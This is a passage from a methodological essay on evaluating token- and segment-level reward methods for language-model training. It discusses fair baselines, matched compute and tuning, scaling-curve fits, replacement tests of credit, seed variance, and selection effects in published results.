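Equal total credit doesn't guarantee equally large updates. Hu and colleagues restrict each token's weight to between 0.25 and 4, with an average of 1. If a fifth of the tokens have weight 4 and the rest 0.25, the average is exactly 1, but the average squared weight is 3.25. If the tokens' gradients were unrelated and equally large, the update would be $\sqrt{3.25}$, or about 1.8, times as long as with equal weights. A higher learning rate might give plain GRPO some of the same benefit. The shuffled version is a good control partly because it has the same spread of weights.

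Using the same settings for every version can also be unfair, because different rewards may need different settings. Wu and colleagues' late reward needed a higher $\lambda$ than their local one, so using the lower value for both would have put the late reward at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues ran RED with the same policy-optimisation settings as their own method, and it scored 13.2 on AlpacaEval, far below GRPO's 37.4. RED had previously improved PPO, so the low score could be due to poor token rewards or to settings that don't suit them. Giving every version the same number of tuning runs would be fairer, though the versions may then end up with different KL weights.

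Small compute overheads are easy to overlook. Hu and colleagues' method took 5.7–9.1% more GPU time than GRPO. At the upper end, it would complete about 92 updates in the time GRPO takes for 100. Sampling continuations adds much more time, which is why Singh and colleagues' step rewards led after the same number of updates but trailed after the same amount of time.

Response length affects both how much compute training takes and how the responses are judged. Near the end of training with Llama-3.1-8B-Base, Hu and colleagues' policy averaged 498 tokens per response, compared with 605 for GRPO's, so it trained on fewer tokens for the same number of responses. Its shorter responses would also be at a disadvantage on a benchmark that favours long answers.

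Researchers choose the starting model, prompts, rewards and tuning budget before training, so they can match them across versions. Answer length and KL divergence result from training, and forcing them to be equal can hide part of a method's effect. If a reward works by discouraging irrelevant sentences, comparing only answers of equal length would remove much of its measured benefit. It is better to choose the main comparison to fit the claim (equal compute for a claim about speed, equal KL for a claim about how efficiently a method moves the policy) and report the other quantities beside it.

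### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

A comparison at one moment in training can't show whether a method learns faster or ends up better. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two by fitting a curve to performance over the whole run. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU hours, mainly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Every 100 steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. The curve is

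$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is performance after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is performance at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

As an invented example, suppose two methods start at 30% and have $B = 1$. One uses a token-level reward, has a ceiling of 50%, and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU hours. The other uses a response-level reward and has a ceiling of 60%, but takes 3,000 GPU hours to get halfway there.

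| GPU hours | Token-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| 3,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.5% | 54.0% |

An experiment that stopped at 1,000 hours would show token-level rewards doing better, while one that stopped at 12,000 hours would show them doing clearly worse. If both ceilings were 60%, the token-level reward would stay ahead throughout, but its lead would eventually shrink towards zero.

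Khatri and colleagues found such reversals in practice. Small batches could look better early on, but large batches reached a higher ceiling. Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early learning but raised the ceiling. Changes to how the loss averages over tokens or normalises advantages mostly affected efficiency. The last result is relevant to fine-grained rewards because many of them reweight the same loss, but Khatri and colleagues left dense rewards for future work.

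They also ran the same recipe three times to see how much the fitted curves varied, and settled on a ±0.02 margin of error for the ceiling. A difference between ceilings of 0.60 and 0.61 would therefore mean little. For their leave-one-out ablations, they fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU hours and checked the predictions against the next 8,000, which matched closely. This tests a claimed ceiling better than extrapolating a curve without checking it against later data.

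One of those ablations had the same problem as removing Han and colleagues' components one at a time. When Khatri and colleagues changed their basic recipe to compute the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing that change from the finished recipe made little difference at the same model size. A component's apparent value depends on what else is in the recipe, so results from ablating token rewards on a weak PPO baseline may not carry over to a strong one.

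This approach needs a change for preference training, because the fitted curve can't turn downwards when overoptimisation lowers true quality. The curve might fit the reward model's score, but human ratings or error rates need their own plot, with enough checkpoints to show a peak. The horizontal gap between two curves then shows how much sooner one method reaches a given quality, and the peak heights show which method can produce the better policy.

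### Testing credit by replacing one part

All these experiments judge credit by training a whole policy on it. A more direct test checks whether the tokens that a method credits really affect the score, and needs no training at all:

1. Cut a response just before the part in question.
2. Keep the original part, let the policy write the rest many times and average the scores.
3. Put a different part in its place and do the same.
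4. Subtract the second average from the first.

Zhang proves that this difference is an unbiased estimate of the part's effect if both branches start from exactly the same state and continue under the same conditions, including the policy, the scoring and the source of the replacement.

The measured value of a word depends on how its replacement is chosen. Suppose, with invented scores, that a response begins "The capital of Australia is", and that continuations from "Canberra" average 1.2 while continuations from "Sydney" average −0.8. If "Sydney" is the replacement, the value of "Canberra" is 2.0. But if the policy writes "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, a replacement drawn from the policy averages 1.0, so the value of "Canberra" is only 0.2. This smaller figure is the advantage, which policy-gradient training estimates. The direct comparison with "Sydney" is more useful for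 measuring how much harm that particular error does.

It also matters that the policy rewrites the text after the changed sentence. Chen and colleagues estimate a sentence's influence by changing it while keeping the other sentences fixed. If the next sentence is "Parliament House is there too", replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" makes both sentences false, so the fall in the score reflects the error in the second sentence as well as the choice of city. If the policy had written "Sydney" itself, it could have continued differently.

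Differences between scores for successive unfinished responses don't test the effect of replacing a token. *VETTA* (2026) notes that its own token credits show how estimated value varies along one response, but not what would have happened with a different token. RED's rewards have the same limitation because the reward model never scores the response with a different token.

Replacement tests need many continuations to measure small effects. If scores vary between continuations with a standard deviation of 1, measuring an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 continuations for each of the two branches, or 20,000 in total for 50 tokens. A sample of tokens is enough, though, if it includes ones with high and low credit from all parts of the responses. Researchers could then check how well the method's credits match the measured effects, and whether they match better than shuffled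 or position-average weights do. Hu and colleagues show four excerpts in which the large weights look sensible, such as one on "Google" in an answer that identified a search engine from too few clues. Researchers could use a replacement test to measure how often large weights fall on tokens that affect the score.

Zhang also warns that feeding the text back into a model may not restore its exact earlier state. A simple check is to run the original part in both branches. The true difference is then zero, so any measured difference is noise, and effects smaller than that noise shouldn't count as credit.

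The difficulty is greater for agents, whose surroundings may contain things the text doesn't record. An agent might use one tool in one hidden situation and a second tool in another, and always succeed. Its records can't show whether the first tool is better, worse or no different overall, because they never include either tool in the other situation. Zhang proves that even the sign of the credit can be impossible to recover from such records. To find it, researchers would have to restore the hidden situation and try both tools.

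A successful replacement test shows that the method accurately assigns credit for the scores it was given, even if those scores are wrong. Repeating the test with human ratings on a smaller sample would show whether the credited phrases improved the answer.

### What published papers report

Zhang examined 42 papers on credit assignment for language models and recorded which controls they reported:

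| Reported | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a single reward for the whole response or task | 40 |
| Ablation of the credit-assignment method | 39 |
| Full parity of model, data and budget | 19 |
| Numerical cost of the method | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly every paper had a baseline and an ablation, but fewer than half matched the model, data and budget completely, and another 21 matched them partly. Seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much one trained policy's score varies but not how different a second training run would be. The audit counts any ablation of the method, so the 39 papers with an ablation didn't necessarily shuffle their weights or use the other controls above.

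The 42 papers aren't a random sample, and they provide little evidence about preference training. Zhang classifies 15 as about reasoning, 23 as about agents or a mixture, and 4 as about systems of several agents. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeated its training, compared with 9 of the other 27. The classification also has some mistakes. Zhang puts RED and SCAR under reasoning and lists a mathematics benchmark for each, although the experiments described earlier tested them on dialogue, summaries and other preference tasks.

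## Seeds, tuning and sample size

An ablation with all the right controls can still give the wrong answer by chance, because the result depends on the choice of test prompts and on random variation between training runs. Repeating the evaluation addresses only the choice of prompts. Just 10 of the 42 papers in Zhang's audit repeated their training. A badly tuned baseline can also produce a false gain, which more prompts or runs won't remove.

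### Two kinds of chance

Suppose researchers train $k$ policies with each of two methods and score every policy on the same $n$ prompts. The standard error of the gap between the methods is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is how much a method's average score varies between training runs, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much the gap varies from one prompt to the next. Testing more prompts shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 1.5 points and each method has one run, the standard error can't fall below 2.1 points, even with unlimited prompts.

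Small test sets make the second term large. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 examples to 500.

Measuring the first term requires retraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes rerunning one fine-tuning recipe and changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and some of the starting weights. The models answered without random sampling, so any difference between runs came from training. This variation was about twice as large as the error that papers usually quote.

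### Wins on a few hundred prompts

In Wu and colleagues' human evaluation, Fine-Grained RLHF won 61 comparisons on overall quality and lost 49, with 90 ties. A sign test ignores the ties and compares the split with tosses of a fair coin. In 110 tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. The split on completeness was 39 to 19, which a fair coin would match or exceed only about 1% of the time.

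Fine-Grained RLHF's overall net lead was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 16, so the result doesn't show that the methods were equally good either. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 6 points would require about 1,200 questions, six times as many as this evaluation used.

Wu and colleagues trained each method three times and drew the judged answers from all three runs. This is better than judging a single run, which might do well by luck. But the sign test treats all 200 questions as independent, so it still understates the uncertainty if one run was unusually good.

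SCAR's win rate of 56.3% against standard RLHF came from 1,000 responses. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.563 \times 0.437}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 59%. That is good evidence that the judge preferred the SCAR answers in this comparison. It doesn't tell us how often SCAR would win if Cao and colleagues trained both policies again.

Suppose the win rate would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points if both policies were retrained, and all the judged responses came from one policy per method. The total standard error would then be $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 3^2}$, or 3.4 points, and the interval would run from just under 50% to 63%. Judging 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only to 3.0 points.

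Benchmark scores have the same limits. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors of about 0.8 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores for 8-billion-parameter models. If two models' errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Three of the four AlpacaEval 2 gains that Zhu and colleagues reported for TGDPO were between 1.7 and 2.2 points, so none of the three would be convincing alone. All four comparisons favored TGDPO, which strengthens the evidence, and scoring both models on the same prompts usually makes the estimated gap more precise. But these standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

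### How many training runs

With $k$ runs per method and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the 95% interval on the difference between two methods is

$$\pm\, t \, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}},$$

where $t$ is larger for small samples because the researchers also have to estimate $s$. For three runs per method, $t$ is 2.78. If $s$ is 1.5 points, the interval is ±3.4 points.

Many reported gains from fine-grained rewards are about this size. Yin and colleagues report a gain of 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 from segment rewards, and Wen and colleagues report gains of 1.7 and 3.9 points on FActScore from statement rewards.

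The table gives the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Standard deviation between runs | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 point | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.5 points | 37 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 points | 394 | 100 | 17 |

The number of runs needed depends heavily on how much scores vary between runs, and this variation differs across experiments. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on programming problems, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1.0 for 7-billion-parameter models. Hu and colleagues' three preference-training runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on AlpacaEval.

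The spread across seeds can be larger when the outcome is a model's values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measures how much models agreed with Democratic positions after five kinds of post-training. The typical standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. A seed count that is enough for one combination could be far too small for another.

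Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. If three scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3. Three similar results are therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

Detecting a large gain doesn't take many seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares SPICE, a method for training machine-learning agents, with reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome, using three runs of each. On familiar tasks, SPICE succeeded 68.7% of the time and the baseline 47.9%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0 points. On unfamiliar tasks, SPICE led by only 5.0 points, but its worst run beat the best baseline run.

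Five runs can be enough to detect a smaller gain when results vary little between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) reports average accuracy of 42.8% for its search-and-reasoning method and 40.4% for a reinforcement-learning baseline, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds. The formula above gives a range of about 1.2 to 3.6 points for the gain. Another baseline, trained by imitation, scored 42.9%, so the results support an advantage only over the reinforcement-learning baseline.

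The spread across runs also depends on which stages of training the researchers repeat. All the *MLToolBench* runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so their spread doesn't include variation from fine-tuning. In fine-grained RLHF, training the reward model adds another source of variation, because two reward models trained on the same labels can make different mistakes. Training five policies against one segment-level reward model would show whether that reward model works reliably, but a claim about segment-level reward models in general requires training several of them.

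### Borrowed settings and equal tuning

Researchers often tune their own method but run the baseline with settings from an earlier paper or a software library. This can make their method look better than the baseline when it isn't. In the following invented example, a fine-grained method makes smaller updates than standard RLHF, so it needs a higher learning rate.

| Learning rate | Standard RLHF | Fine-grained |
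|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 | 26 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 27 | 30 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 21 | 27 |

In this example, the two methods are equally good when each uses its own best learning rate. If the researchers use the fine-grained method's best rate for both, they will report a 3-point gain from fine-grained rewards. If they use standard RLHF's best rate for both, they will report a 4-point loss. More seeds wouldn't correct either mistake, because every run would repeat it.

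An equal search works like this:

1. Give each method the same number of trial runs. Settings that only one method has, such as weights on its reward models, count towards its total.
2. Choose a range that suits each method, and widen it if the best value is at the edge.
3. Pick the settings on validation prompts, using the same measure for both methods.
4. Train again with new seeds and report results on prompts that played no part in the search.

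The methods being compared need the same number of tuning trials because luck also affects the search. If the settings make no difference and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 5 runs will on average be about 1.7 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 2.8. A method with 20 trials would then appear about 1.1 points better than an equally good method with 5.

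Wu and colleagues tuned the two methods fairly equally. For each method, they considered three values for each of the learning rate, the KL weight, $\lambda$ and the number of sampled outputs, or 81 combinations. At about 15 hours per question-answering run, trying all 81 would take around 50 days on two GPUs. They also searched over Fine-Grained RLHF's relevance and completeness weights, which Preference RLHF doesn't have. Some extra search is unavoidable when a method has more settings, but it gives that method more chances to score well.

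Cao and colleagues instead used the same PPO settings for every method and don't describe a separate hyperparameter search for standard RLHF. SCAR also has a setting for how much of the score to redistribute, which they set to 0.8 for film reviews and dialogue and 1.0 for summaries. Part of SCAR's lead could therefore come from settings that suited it better than standard RLHF.

### What remained after equal tuning

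Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much tuning matters for DPO and seven related methods. For most methods, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates. The search wasn't equal across all methods, since SimPO had only one learning rate in the 8-billion-parameter experiment. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

One of the methods, ORPO, normally combines fine-tuning on good answers and preference training in a single stage. In this form it scored 14.8 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, while DPO scored 23.4. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage, as DPO had, and removed the fine-tuning term from its loss, it scored 24.1, slightly higher than DPO.

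They also added a $\beta$ setting to ORPO and to ASFT, a similar method. Tuning it raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On Reddit summaries, it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. After tuning, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% on summaries. With 500 summaries per method, those differences are too small to rank those seven.

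Equal tuning didn't remove every difference between the methods. Four of them are pairwise and train on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The other four are pointwise and push each response's score up or down separately. On Arena-Hard, with the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5, and the pointwise methods between 13.5 and 17.3. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" were assigned at random, the chance that every pairwise method would outscore every pointwise one is 1 in 70.

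Gorbatovski and colleagues report each method's peak score, which partly reflects luck in the search over settings. They therefore also averaged the scores from each method's three best settings, and every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2. The separation was much less clear with a 3-billion-parameter model, so the pairwise advantage may depend on model size.

An earlier comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024) shows how much the preference data can matter compared with the algorithm. The figures are changes in average score across their evaluation categories for 13-billion-parameter policies.

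| Change | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| PPO instead of DPO | +0.7 |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13-billion | +0.6 |
| Ratings of separate aspects, averaged, instead of one overall rating | +0.7 |
| Best preference dataset instead of the worst | +9.5 |

PPO's lead is small but fairly consistent, since it beat DPO on all five datasets. A paired t-test on the five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. The choice of dataset has a much larger effect, but not all of it reflects the quality of the preferences, because the 14 datasets also differed in size and source. The worst one lowered the average mainly by making the model less safe.

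The third row is the closest to fine-grained feedback. Both versions used UltraFeedback and gave each response one final score, but one version calculated that score by averaging ratings for separate aspects. This difference had no larger an effect than switching algorithms. If a study of fine-grained rewards also changes the preference dataset, the new data could easily have a larger effect than the rewards.

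### Gains that shrank on re-evaluation

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published mathematics models with the same software and hardware. They sampled answers to the small benchmarks ten times and tuned the sampling settings for each model. One of those benchmarks, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In a separate test of 20 repeated evaluations, the same model's scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. Using a different computing cluster changed the score by up to 8 points.

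The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and for several models trained from it with reinforcement learning. The errors are standard deviations over ten evaluations.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
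| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. FastCuRL improved on AIME'24, but much of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME'25 problems. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning did help models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. On MATH500, a larger test, the Oat-Zero method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.3% to 79.4%, with standard deviations of only 0.5 and 0.3 points. The caution therefore applies to small gains on small tests, not to reinforcement learning in general.

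These re-evaluations used the released models, so the errors in the table come from sampling new answers and don't include variation between training runs. Taking ten samples per problem also doesn't measure how a model would do on different problems, so the results on AIME'25 are useful.

Chance could account for part of PURE's 22.5-point gain on AMC23 from adding answer checks. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw scores on the benchmark's 40 problems vary by up to 13 points without retraining.

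### Many variants, one result

Researchers developing a method usually try several ways to divide the reward, scale it and combine it with other terms. If a paper reports only the best variant, part of the reported gain comes from the luck that helped that variant score highest.

Suppose a team tries ten variants, none of them truly better than the baseline, and trains each one once. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best variant will score about 2.3 points above the baseline's true average. If the team runs an independent test of each variant at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" improvement. Choosing among several benchmarks or starting models makes a false positive more likely.

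Some of the variants may really be better, but the winner's lead will usually shrink when the team trains it again. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the share of a variant's lead that we should expect to last is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 31\%.$$

A variant that finished 3 points above the average variant would then be about 0.9 points better in expectation.

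Choosing the best checkpoint within a run has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest toxicity on validation prompts in their toxicity experiment, and the one with the highest validation reward in question answering. They applied the same rule to both methods and took their final scores from separate test prompts. Without separate test prompts, the rule would favour whichever method fluctuated more during training, since it would have more extreme checkpoints to choose from. *MLToolBench* avoids the problem by evaluating every run's final checkpoint.

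Selection also happens at publication, where Verma remarks that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many variants the researchers tried, so papers need to report that number and the results of the failed variants. Researchers can also choose a winner, fix its settings, train both it and the baseline with new seeds, and test the resulting policies on new prompts. The luck that helped the variant win then can't carry over into the result.
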